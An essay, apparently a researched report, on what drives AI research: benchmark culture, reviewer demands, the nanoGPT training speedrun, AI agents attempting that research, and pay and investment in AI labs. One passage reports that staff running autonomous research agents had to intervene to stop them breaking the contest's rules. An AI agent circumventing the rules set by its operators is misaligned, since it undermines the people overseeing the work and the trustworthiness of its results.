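*Whose Safety?* (2026) compares 2,182 papers on AI safety with 4,226 on AI ethics, all from 2020 to 2025. It finds that 93.8% of the safety papers use automated metrics as evidence, against 68.5% of the ethics papers. About 1% of the safety papers study people, and 0.8% draw on systems in use. Safety researchers therefore seem to like automatic measurement nearly as much as the researchers in Birhane's sample liked performance, though this doesn't show that they chase records, since an automated metric need not involve a leaderboard.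 Of the safety papers, 97.1% appeared at machine-learning and language-processing venues, where many reviewers presumably share that preference. An attraction to numbers therefore can't by itself explain why people choose capabilities over safety.

### What reviewers ask for

A typical results table has a row for each method and a column for each dataset, with the best score in bold, so a record is much quicker to check than an idea. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, argue that reviewers under time pressure give too much weight to signals that are easy to check, such as benchmark scores. Because many reviewers take the same shortcut, adding a third or fourth reviewer doesn't average out the error.

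*State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) suggests that benchmarks became central to machine learning partly because the field had so many bitter disputes about theory. Reviewers who disagree about how intelligence works can still agree that a score of 91% is higher than 90%. When scores on a benchmark near the maximum, researchers design a harder one, which makes new records possible. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), the laboratories that set those records gain recognition, downloads, citations and public trust.

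Some reviewers accept a paper only if it sets a record. Birhane and colleagues cite a 2019 essay by the language-processing researcher Anna Rogers, who called this practice "reject-if-not-SOTA". There is little direct evidence of how common it is. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight researchers about leaderboards for language models. All three who worked on language processing said that reviewers expect comparisons with state-of-the-art models, and one called it a tradition. The two in human-computer interaction and the two in systems and privacy felt no such pressure. Reviewers in human-computer interaction accept studies of older models, and reviewers in privacy look for formal guarantees.

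One of the eight said that reviewers sometimes asked why the authors had not used a larger model, even though no university could have afforded one. Another avoided crowded benchmarks and looked for areas the leaderboards covered badly, so pressure from reviewers can also push people towards neglected problems.

Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight people, too few to establish how a discipline behaves. Sadeghi recruited the five doctoral students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers through his department at the University of Waterloo and through acquaintances. Five knew little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. Expecting a comparison is also a weaker demand than expecting a win. Still, most of the group distrusted the rankings, and several used them anyway to narrow their choice of model. The text describes this distrust as shared by all eight, but the tally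 of interview codes lists it for six. If this is common, a researcher may put a benchmark table in a paper without believing that it measures anything important.

An author who needs a winning row in a results table can get one without a better idea, perhaps most easily by choosing the datasets. Suppose a new method is only as good as its rival, so that each has an even chance of winning on any dataset. If the author tries ten datasets, the new method has an 83% chance of winning on at least four, and the author can then report only four wins. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) cites evidence that which model wins often depends more on the test set than on the method. Birhane and colleagues found that authors rarely justified their choice of datasets.

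Another way is to tune one's own method more carefully than the rival's. Liao, Taori and colleagues, in *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), collected such problems from 107 surveys of different parts of machine learning. In recommender systems, a well-tuned version of an old method beat all the newer ones. In information retrieval, a method from 2004 outperformed every neural network proposed by 2019. In machine translation, unreported settings could change the usual score, BLEU, by up to 1.8 points, while the gap between first and second place on one dataset was 0.14.

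All of this can happen without dishonesty. An author who believes in a method will work harder on it than on competing methods, and will stop looking for errors once it beats them. Reviewers who ask for record results reward this behaviour, though they can't see it.

### Few datasets, from a dozen institutions

Reviewers are more likely to trust a dataset that everyone knows. Bernard Koch, who later wrote the history of benchmarking with Peterson, studied this preference in 2021 with Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster, and described the results in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). They used Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets used to test their methods, to follow tens of thousands of papers in about 130 task communities, groups of researchers working on the same problem.

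Many of these communities relied on a few datasets, and from 2015 onwards their work became increasingly concentrated on them. Researchers created new datasets for their own tasks, but they preferred to borrow established ones made for other tasks. Language-processing researchers created more datasets and borrowed fewer than others did. About 400 institutions had produced datasets, but the datasets from roughly 12 of them accounted for at least half of all use, mostly because each had one or two popular ones.

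Researchers concentrate on a few datasets partly because a good one can cost millions of dollars, and few organisations have, for instance, recordings from self-driving cars. Koch also told AIhub that a researcher may know of a more suitable dataset and still need a widely recognised one for the paper to seem legitimate. Popular datasets also come with years of published scores, whereas an author using a new one has to run every rival method from scratch. A dataset becomes more useful for comparison as more people use it, and researchers couldn't compare results at all without some concentration.

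Koch cautioned that the study measured a risk and did not show that concentration had distorted anyone's results. The finding about institutions seems to matter more for which problems researchers choose. If American companies and elite universities make the datasets that everyone uses, a doctoral student elsewhere will tend to work on problems that interested those institutions, whatever her own motives are.

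### Why the rankings held up

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), explains why he thinks benchmarks worked, even though he accepts most of the complaints about them. In theory, the scores should have been worthless because thousands of teams tuned their methods on the same few test sets.

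CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, shows the size of the puzzle. More than 15,000 papers report results on it, and its test set has 10,000 images. Suppose *k* teams had each fixed a model in advance and tested it once on *n* images. By a standard bound, with 95% confidence, no score would differ from the model's true accuracy by more than

√(ln(2*k*/0.05) ÷ 2*n*)

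With 15,000 models and 10,000 images, the bound is about 2.6 percentage points, which is tolerable. But it holds only if nobody looks at earlier scores before designing a model, and everybody looked at them. In the worst case, the leading models would have learned the quirks of those 10,000 images and little that applied to others.

Hardt reports that models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, and that the ImageNet order carries over to many other datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as unlike ImageNet as they could in everything but size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same, but the accuracy figures did not carry over. Hardt concludes that benchmarks reliably rank models, but that it is a mistake to read a score as a fixed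 property of a model.

Liao and colleagues found similar evidence in other people's studies. A decade of reuse had caused little or no overfitting on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, the Netflix Prize and more than 100 public competitions. This is compatible with the failures they found in recommender systems and information retrieval, which came from comparing new methods with badly tuned old ones, not from reusing test sets. The ImageNot researchers, by contrast, trained every design themselves on the same data.

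Hardt's evidence weakens the explanation that researchers were drawn to capabilities work because they were chasing meaningless numbers. In image recognition, at least, designs that moved up the ranking usually worked better elsewhere too. A researcher who wanted real progress and one who wanted citations could sensibly have chosen the same project, which makes their motives even harder to tell apart.

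Hardt doubts that this reliability will last for language models. Developers train them on huge amounts of web text, and a weaker model may win because its training data included more material resembling the test. Giving every model the same extra training for the task before testing can correct for this. Combining many tasks into one ranking causes another problem, which has no perfect solution. Suppose a leaderboard averages models' ranks across three tasks, and model A beats model B on two of them but loses on the third. A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weak models join and finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third, A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67. B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

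The last difficulty is finding someone to mark the answers when a model is as good as its examiners. Models can mark one another's answers, but they tend to favour their own. Statisticians can correct this bias with a small number of human labels, but when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

### Papers without a winning score

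Two position papers at ICML in 2026 proposed changes to what reviewers reward. In one, Lotfi and colleagues borrow the biological term exaptation, which describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. For instance, jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the ear. Similarly, the graphics chips used for deep learning began as hardware for computer games. They argue that an idea can be useful later only if researchers keep it alive in the meantime, and that a field with one main standard of success will abandon too many ideas early.

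They want conferences to score papers separately on several criteria, such as novelty and benchmark results, and accept the best from each list. A partial lottery could decide among papers of nearly equal quality. They also want venues and long-term funding for work that nobody can yet compare with anything else. They think safety research needs this most. Whether a picture contains a bird is a matter of fact, but people have to discuss and agree on what makes a system safe or aligned, and an early benchmark may fix the wrong definition.

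Their best-documented example is the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer thought it "may not yet be quite strong enough for NIPS", as NeurIPS was then known. It became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. But the conference accepted it, so the example also shows that the review system could overcome a reviewer's doubts. All such examples have this problem, because the ideas that people can name are the ones that survived. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare their proposal to protecting biodiversity, which people support without knowing which species will matter. The comparison justifies some protection but doesn't show how much research money to spend on it.

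Diaz-Rodriguez asks for a smaller change. Authors would state an idea about how models work, say what pattern a real model should show if the idea is right, and design an experiment to look for that pattern. Reviewers would judge the idea and the test, and would not reject a paper mainly because it lacked a record score. In his invented example, a researcher suspects that longer prompts make a language model stick more closely to its topic. She tests this on three freely available models with prompts of 10 to 200 tokens (words or parts of words), and includes an older kind of network that should not show the effect. He predicts that a reviewer today would ask why she had not used the newest commercial models.

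An author can also unintentionally design a private test that confirms a favourite theory. Clear predictions and control experiments can make such tests as rigorous as benchmarks, as Diaz-Rodriguez argues, but somebody has to check that they do. Koch told AIhub that perhaps five graduate students might be able to evaluate a specialised paper in detail, while a benchmark makes the paper's contribution clear to everyone else. Either proposal would need many more reviewers to read papers in that detail, and reviewers are already short of time. In 2026 ICML began giving Gold and Silver designations for the quality of reviews, and Lotfi and colleagues want the best reviews to count as citable publications.

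## The nanoGPT speedrun and the pleasure of visible progress

Some people compete on benchmarks even though no reviewer or funder asks them to. The nanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan began in 2024, is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Its rules list no prize money and entrants don't have to write a paper, so it is a good place to look for enjoyment as a motive.

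### The rule and the record log

Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the project's public repository, sets the task. Entrants train a neural network on eight Nvidia H100s, a type of data-centre chip, until it reaches a loss of 3.28 or lower on text it has not trained on. The text comes from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The loss measures how badly the model predicts each next token:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

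Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test text. A loss of 3.28 means that, on geometric average, the model gave the right token a probability of e^(−3.28), or about 1 in 27. Jordan took this target from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had written a program to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Karpathy's program took 45 minutes, which became the first record.

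Entrants can change the network, the training method and the code, but not the stream of text. Because the loss varies a little between runs, they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. The log lists each record's time, date, contributors and main change, and includes the run's output for nearly all of them.

| Record | Date | Minutes | Main change |
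|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's program |
| 2 | 6 June 2024 | 31.4 | Better-tuned step size and a newer way of encoding word order |
| 3 | 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new optimiser |
| 5 | 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | Several updates to the network's design |
| 7 | 18 October 2024 | 12.0 | A newer version of PyTorch, the software library |
| 12 | 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | A faster tool for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones |
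| 20 | 16 January 2025 | 2.99 | A bundle of changes by six people |

After a quiet summer, 19 records fell in less than four months, about one every six days. Progress later slowed when the record was near three minutes, then resumed. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from that later period, with a rough estimate of how much time each saved. The estimates range from half a second to four seconds and total about 28 seconds.

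METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported that the record had fallen to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds) by March 2026, and counted 77 records by 36 contributors. In June, Wang (2026) reported a claim that an automated system from the company Recursive Superintelligence had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. That would make training about 35 times faster than with Karpathy's program.

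The contest has had a small case of Goodhart's law. The clock did not count preparation time, so entrants could use a compiler setting that took about 25 minutes beforehand and saved about three seconds of the timed run. Jordan banned the setting after record 21 and retimed that record, which rose from 2.93 minutes to just under 3 minutes.

### What Muon changed

At each step of training, a program calculates the gradient, which is the direction to change the parameters in to reduce the loss. An optimiser then uses the gradient to update the parameters. Adam, the usual optimiser, adjusts the size of the change separately for each parameter, while Muon works out the change for each large matrix, or table, of parameters as a whole.

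A few patterns of change tend to dominate the gradient for a matrix, so Muon makes all the patterns about equally strong. Any matrix *G* can be split into *U S Vᵀ*, where *S* holds the strengths of the patterns and *U* and *V* hold their directions. Muon averages recent gradients and then replaces the result with something close to its *U Vᵀ*, which keeps the directions but drops the differences in strength.

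Calculating the split exactly would be too slow. Muon instead scales the matrix down and applies a formula five times, which changes each strength *x* to

3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵

If two patterns start with strengths of 0.9 and 0.1, they end at about 0.68 and 0.71. These are only roughly equal, but Jordan found that the remaining differences hardly matter. He reports that training with Adam takes about 1.5 times as much text to reach the same performance as training with Muon, and that Muon adds less than 2% to the running time.

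Jordan credits Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse with the idea of using such a formula, which he tried after Bernstein sent him a draft of their paper. Many of the details came from an earlier speed contest on CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny pictures. The log lists Jordan and Bernstein together for record 3.

Muon then spread beyond the contest. METR reports that the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI used it to train their large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. So a tool from a contest on a 124-million-parameter model helped build commercial systems thousands of times larger. An employer can easily see from the log who deserves credit for Muon, but the log doesn't record what Jordan gained from that credit in job offers or pay.

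Most of the contest's ideas are less likely to be used so widely. Jordan expects some of them, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, not to work in larger models. But when he scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the larger GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's program. Karpathy has also reused many of the contest's improvements in nanochat, his small training project. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, he says he can now beat the original GPT-2 for about $73, whereas OpenAI's training run cost about $43,000 in 2019.

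People disagree about whether speedrunning as a hobby matters for AI safety. In the comments on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, one reader compared it to a hobbyist growing harmless bacteria a little more efficiently, which would hardly bring a biological weapon closer. The comparison seems fair for a change that saves half a second on one kind of chip, but it describes Muon poorly, and nobody could have been sure beforehand which kind of result an entrant would find.

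### Cheap attempts, most of which fail

A run now takes less than a minute and a half, although the software may need several minutes to prepare the code first. A student can therefore test an idea in a morning. Karpathy's figures imply that eight H100s rent for about $24 an hour, so the timed part of a run costs about 57 cents. Ten runs to confirm a result would cost less than $6, not counting preparation time.

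Entrants also don't need a brilliant idea. METR sorted the records by how original their ideas were and found that, of the 31-fold speed-up to March 2026, shallow and moderate changes accounted for a factor of about 21 and deeper ideas for a further factor of only about 1.5. Record 7, for example, came from installing a newer version of a library. Of the first 20 records, only Muon introduced an idea that METR classed as invented in the contest, compared with a third of the later records.

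Jordan also openly offers public credit. In his repository, he gives the official goal as "gotta go fast" and invites anyone who sets a record to post it and "vacuum up all the clout". He promises to repost such announcements as widely as he can. He quotes the computer scientist Ben Recht, who wrote that AI advances "by inventing games and gloating to goad others to play".

A falling record can make the work look more pleasant than it is, because the log leaves out the failures. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried a couple of dozen ideas. They tested each idea with one run, eliminated about a third, and tested most of the rest with eight runs. One change made training about 13 seconds faster but missed the target loss. Another sped up each step as the mathematics predicted, but it forced the software to prepare its code three times, which took more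 time than the faster steps saved.

The idea that worked took about 15 lines of code. When a model relates a token to earlier ones, part of the result repeats what the network already carries about the current token, so the students tried removing the repeated part. When they removed all of it in three layers, every run missed the target. They then let the network learn how much to remove in each place, using 36 adjustable numbers across six layers. The loss fell enough for them to cut 30 of the 1,440 training steps, and they claimed a record of 81.2 seconds, an improvement of 0.6 seconds.

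A recent record run took almost 86 seconds on the students' rented H100s, about four seconds longer than the official time. That gap between two sets of the same chips was several times larger than the students' improvement, which they could detect only by repeatedly comparing the old and new code on one machine.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contributors. Their answers implied roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, most of it on ideas that failed. At the current record, 1% is less than a second. People who keep going presumably enjoy the search, or want the credit badly enough to put up with it.

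### What people say about their motives

The contest provides little direct testimony about why people enter. The Yale students did their project for a course on AI infrastructure, and their teachers supplied the chips. Jordan's offer of clout shows what he thought would attract others, but not why he took part himself. METR's interviews covered hours rather than reasons.

The remaining evidence about contributors' motives is their behaviour. Jordan contributed to nine of the first 21 records, and another entrant, You Jiacheng, contributed to five. Someone who returns that often without a prize probably likes the work. They may also, or instead, want a job at an AI company or want to learn how to train language models.

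The best-known statement about enjoyment comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a much more senior researcher and one of the pioneers of neural networks. In 2015 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked him why he continued his research when he expected governments to misuse it. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Raffi Khatchadourian reported the exchange in The New Yorker.

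The remark echoed J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. At a 1954 hearing on his security clearance, Oppenheimer said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success.

Hinton's answer is good evidence of his own motive, because it was less flattering than the usual arguments would have been. We can infer little from it about how common that motive is, since researchers who work mainly for a salary or to cure diseases are less likely to give a memorable answer. His answer also concerns discovery, which is only part of the speedrun's appeal. For example, the log includes an entry for installing a newer library, which involved no discovery.

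A former OpenAI employee offers some direct evidence that public credit matters to researchers. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, he says that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication, and that this affected which projects people took on. Someone who expected the company to block a paper would ask, "Why would I pour all this time into it?" He spoke anonymously and about one employer, but he was describing choices he had seen colleagues make, which is more direct evidence of their motives than a count of papers.

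### Interesting problems and useful ones

Many machine-learning researchers seem to prefer interesting problems to useful ones. Research attracts people who like new ideas, and useful work can go undone because it looks dull. This complicates the claim that enjoyment draws people to capabilities work. Much of the progress in language models has come from using more data and larger networks, which offers less room for cleverness than inventing a new method. If researchers had followed only their curiosity, many would have avoided some of this work.

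The score limits this preference, because an elegant method earns nothing in the speedrun unless it saves time. In a field without an agreed measure, such a method may still impress reviewers even if it does nothing useful. The contest therefore appeals to curiosity but also makes entrants test their ideas by measuring training time, which may be why hobbyists have been so productive.

Safety research can offer some of the same pleasures. In red-teaming, people attack a model to find out how it fails, for example by searching for a prompt that makes it give forbidden instructions. They can often see within seconds whether an attack worked, and every new defence gives them another puzzle. Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a network, seems closer to the kind of discovery Hinton meant. But a researcher may find a convincing explanation and have no simple number to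 show that it is correct.

These comparisons are inferences from what the work involves, not accounts from people who have tried both. Demand for training places does suggest that safety research is attractive. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety, rose about twentyfold in three years. Its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says universities have no shortage of students.

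Applicants may be worried about AI or looking for a career, so their numbers don't measure enjoyment. But the numbers make it hard to argue that safety research is a small field because people find it boring. When a programme turns most applicants away, the shortage is more likely to be in funding, mentors or jobs. Access to the newest models may also matter. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that some researchers feel their work is less relevant without it.

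### When agents do the tinkering

A task with quick runs and a clear score is also easy to hand to an AI agent, a program that can write code, run it and decide what to try next. In an early test in 2025, agents received the code for one record and tried to reproduce the next. Without hints about the change, they recovered no more than 20% of the human speed-up.

By April 2026 the official log credited agents in four records, each time alongside a person. METR judged none of the four ideas deep, but found them similar to recent human entries. One system, Station, discovered that a setting had been having no effect in the compiled code for months, which no one had noticed. The log doesn't show how much people guided the agents or how many attempts failed, so these records are weak evidence of how well agents work alone.

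Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and trains models, ran larger tests on another version of the contest. Entrants mainly change the optimiser and its settings, and the entry that reaches the target in the fewest training steps wins, however long each step takes. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents did about 10,000 runs over two weeks. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

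The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they relied on new human records to keep improving. When the company required every idea to be new, they could not beat the starting program. The staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also to restart agents and stop them breaking the rules. One agent repeatedly reported that it had run out of ideas and waited for instructions, once for two and a half hours.

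In August 2026 Prime Intellect repeated the exercise with 18 models, 153 runs and no internet access. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that the best agent, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726. By then the claimed human record was 2,600, so the agent had closed 81.7% of the gap. No run produced a fundamentally new method. The strongest models mostly tried the same ideas as the others but tested them more carefully, repeating uncertain results and returning to ideas that had failed under earlier conditions.

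Agents were still expensive. In July METR (2026) estimated an "expenditure horizon" for the original contest, meaning the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, it put the horizon between zero and $3,000. METR's very rough estimate for human labour is $2,500 per 1% gain, so on these figures agents are competitive with people for about the first 1% and less cost-effective after that. The estimate is preliminary, and the claimed time of 77.34 seconds suggests that a specialised system can do better, though Wang does not give its cost.

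Companies report much larger gains on their own tasks. Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* repeats a claim from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that Claude can make training code run about 52 times faster. The size of such a speedup depends heavily on the starting code. Making an unoptimised program 52 times faster could be easier than getting another 1% from one that dozens of people have spent two years improving.

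The person running an agent keeps some of the pleasures of the contest. The number still falls, perhaps overnight, and a human name still appears beside the agent's in the log. People also choose the task, write the rules and judge whether a result is real. They lose the small surprise of seeing their own idea work, which doesn't matter if they mainly wanted a faster model. That surprise may be what the Yale students enjoyed when they got their first clear improvement after many failures.

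Automation could eventually allow this kind of research to continue without anyone enjoying it, as long as someone was willing to pay for the chips. In the talk *the era of (auto) research*, Prime Intellect researcher Bakouch (2026) suggests using the speedrun to train models as well as test them, rewarding a model whenever it beats the last record.

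## From the ImageNet win to nine-figure pay offers

Entrants in the speedrun compete without prize money, but a benchmark result can be worth a great deal to a company that wants to hire the people behind it. The best early example is the 2012 ImageNet contest. Within six months of winning it, three researchers at the University of Toronto sold Google their company, which had no product and no other employees.

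### How a score became a price

The organisers gave every team about 1.2 million training photographs, labelled with 1,000 categories. Each program then had to label photographs it had never seen. It could make five guesses for each one, and the organisers counted an error only when all five were wrong, since a photograph may show several things. The Toronto network, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won with an error rate of 15.3%, about two-fifths lower than the runner-up's 26.2%.

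Krizhevsky trained the network on one computer with two Nvidia graphics cards. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public*, he refined and retrained it for a year until it outperformed its competitors. Hinton told the museum that Sutskever thought they should do it, that "Alex made it work, and I got the Nobel Prize." Very few machine-learning researchers used neural networks before the win, and almost all came to use them afterwards.

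The three had set up their company, DNNresearch, in 2012. Google bought it in March 2013 for its research on deep neural networks, according to the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013). BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, a blog post that draws on Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, describes an auction at the 2012 NeurIPS conference in which Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind, then a young London start-up, bid for the company. Google reportedly paid $44 million, or nearly $15 million per employee, but The Next Web's *Google acquires Canadian neural networks startup DNNresearch* (2013) noted that the parties did not disclose the price.

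Every team had worked from the same photographs, so a bidder who didn't understand neural networks could still compare error rates of 15.3% and 26.2% and conclude that these three people could do something nobody else could. Any company could read the paper describing their method, but few people in 2012 had the skill to make such a network train properly, and the quickest way to get that skill was to hire them.

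The score probably explains only part of the price, since Hinton already had a considerable reputation after decades of work on neural networks. There is also no sign that the three researchers built the network to sell it. The sale matters more for later researchers, who knew that a large enough lead on a benchmark could make them rich.

### From universities to companies

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that 21% of new AI PhD graduates went into industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 puts the share at 41% in 2011 and 71% in 2022, when 20% stayed in academia.

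These figures suggest that the share going to companies rose by nearly three percentage points a year before the ImageNet win and by about the same amount afterwards. The comparison is rough because the two sources may define an AI doctorate differently, but it does not support the idea that the win, or the sale that followed, started the movement out of universities. Companies also had more data and computing power, and there were never enough professorships for everyone with a doctorate.

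Start-ups that do only research are the newest competitors for students. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* describes a recruiting frenzy that is drawing promising students away from academia. One such student, Ben Spector, then about 25, took leave from his doctorate at Stanford in September 2025 to run a laboratory called Flapping Airplanes.

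### Pay offers and equity

In 2025 Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and tried to staff it by outbidding its rivals. *Neuron Makers*, an online account of the field, cites press reports of packages worth more than $100 million, paid over several years and largely in Meta stock. The figures did not come from Meta.

Such an offer can also be worth less than the headline figure. A hypothetical package of $100 million over four years might consist of $10 million in cash and $90 million in stock. If the share price falls by a third before the researcher receives any of the stock, the package is worth $70 million, though the price could also rise. A researcher who leaves after a year might keep only a quarter of the $70 million, or $17.5 million, which is still more than most scientists could earn in several careers.

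More is known about the terms of equity at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 than about the amounts. Employees receive shares that vest, meaning they own them only after working at the company for a set time. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on an interview with the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, gives the waiting period at Anthropic as six months. In *The Flood*, an essay on AI safety money in American politics, Leicht expects employees of the leading AI developers to receive windfalls within months, as their companies go public. How much each researcher gets will depend on the share price and on how long they have stayed.

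### What investors pay for

Researchers who don't want a job at a large company can now raise money to start their own laboratories, which journalists call neolabs. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35%, or at most ten, had released a commercial product. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration.

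Much of the money went to companies founded by a few famous people. Sutskever, one of the three ImageNet winners, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 after serving as OpenAI's chief scientist. The company has reportedly raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, which has a product, a service for customising models. If The Economist's total includes both sums in full, the two laboratories account for more than two-fifths of it.

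Most such companies have no revenue, so investors cannot be paying for that. Sutskever said on a podcast in November 2025 that he had some promising ideas and wanted to investigate them. Mint notes that he promised neither a product nor a breakthrough. In January 2026, investors put $180 million into Flapping Airplanes at a valuation of $1.5 billion, when Spector had no plans to make money soon and no product idea. The company then raised another $1 billion, still with nothing to sell, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*.

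The investors do expect revenue eventually. Flapping Airplanes is looking for ways to train and run models with less data and computing power. Ámbito explains that a method that greatly reduced those costs could be valuable to every company already running AI on a large scale. An investor can therefore fund the laboratory even if they think it will almost certainly fail. Suppose it would be worth $150 billion if its method worked and nothing if it didn't. At a valuation of $1.5 billion, an investor would break even on average with a 1% chance of success, ignoring the years of waiting and the shares that later investors would receive.

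A laboratory may also have value even if its idea fails, because large companies want its staff. *בלי מוצר ובלי הכנסות*, a report on the same trend in the Israeli newspaper Globes, describes a first investment of $100 million or $200 million as a way to secure a small team of leading researchers before OpenAI, Google or Meta can offer them enormous pay packages. On this account, investors are bidding for people much as Google did in 2012, except that the team stays independent for a while.

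Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026 to automate scientific experiments, beginning with machine learning. According to Inc. Russia, the company had 43 employees when it raised $1.2 billion in its first round, or about $28 million per employee, and it has not disclosed any commercial product. Most of that money will presumably go on computing, so the per-employee figure isn't comparable with pay.

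Hinton is funding capabilities research as one of Discovery Loop's more than 200 private investors, though he has repeatedly warned of existential risk from AI, especially from a system that exceeds human intelligence and acts on its own. Safety specialists worry that programs able to improve their own training methods could speed up AI development considerably. Hinton may have invested because he hopes for advances in medicine, which the company says it will work on later.

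Neolabs are a small and unusual part of the market, though. Mint cites the research firm PitchBook's figure that American AI start-ups raised $222 billion in 2025, while the 29 neolabs raised about a tenth of that over two years. Critics quoted in the article think most neolabs have little chance of making a profit. Neolab funding shows that some investors will pay for expected capability years before there is anything to sell, but not that investors in general have stopped caring about revenue.

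### Spending on capabilities and on safety

Nobody has a reliable total for either kind of spending. The closest available figures measure different things.

| Figure | Amount per year | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised by American AI start-ups in 2025, from Mint | $222 billion | Start-ups of every kind, including money for sales, computing and products | The internal budgets of companies such as Google and Meta |
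| Money raised by 29 neolabs, from Singh | About $11.5 billion, averaged over two years | Start-ups that put research first, some with safety as a stated aim | The older laboratories and the large technology companies |
| Western donations for AI safety, from ChinaTalk | $250 million to $600 million | An estimate of philanthropic funding | Companies' own safety teams and government spending |

The start-up figure is between 370 and 890 times the donations. This ratio overstates how much more people spend on capabilities, because it counts start-ups that may do no capabilities research, such as one that sells an AI tool to dentists. But it also leaves out what the largest companies spend on their own models, which would raise it.

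The neolabs make a better comparison because they exist mainly to do research. They raised roughly 19 to 46 times as much per year as safety work received in donations. But a neolab may take years to spend what it raises. The comparison also omits what AI companies spend on their own safety work, including computing power.

Safe Superintelligence is hard to classify as either a safety or a capabilities company. Singh quotes its website as promising "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and the company intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Counting its $8 billion as safety funding would add at least 13 years' worth of donations at the upper estimate. Until the company publishes safety research that others can use, it seems more reasonable to count the money as capabilities funding, because its investors will make money only if it builds something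 powerful.

These problems are too small to reverse the comparison. Flapping Airplanes alone raised more in its second round than all Western donors give to AI safety in a year, even by the higher estimate of their giving.

### Two researchers who left

In September 2026, researchers Jacob Coxon and Robert O'Callahan both left highly paid work over their beliefs, so money does not always decide what people do.

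Coxon, who was 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on its pretraining team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from a huge collection of text, so he was doing capabilities work. He had done such work for three years, first at OpenAI, and moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety. In the posts announcing his departure, quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives".

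By his own account, Coxon left Anthropic before his equity vested, as the press reported. He told Mills that he had been there for four months and needed six. He could have received some shares by staying two more months, but he didn't give back any he already owned. He says he has nothing to gain now from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which could lose value if people act on his warnings.

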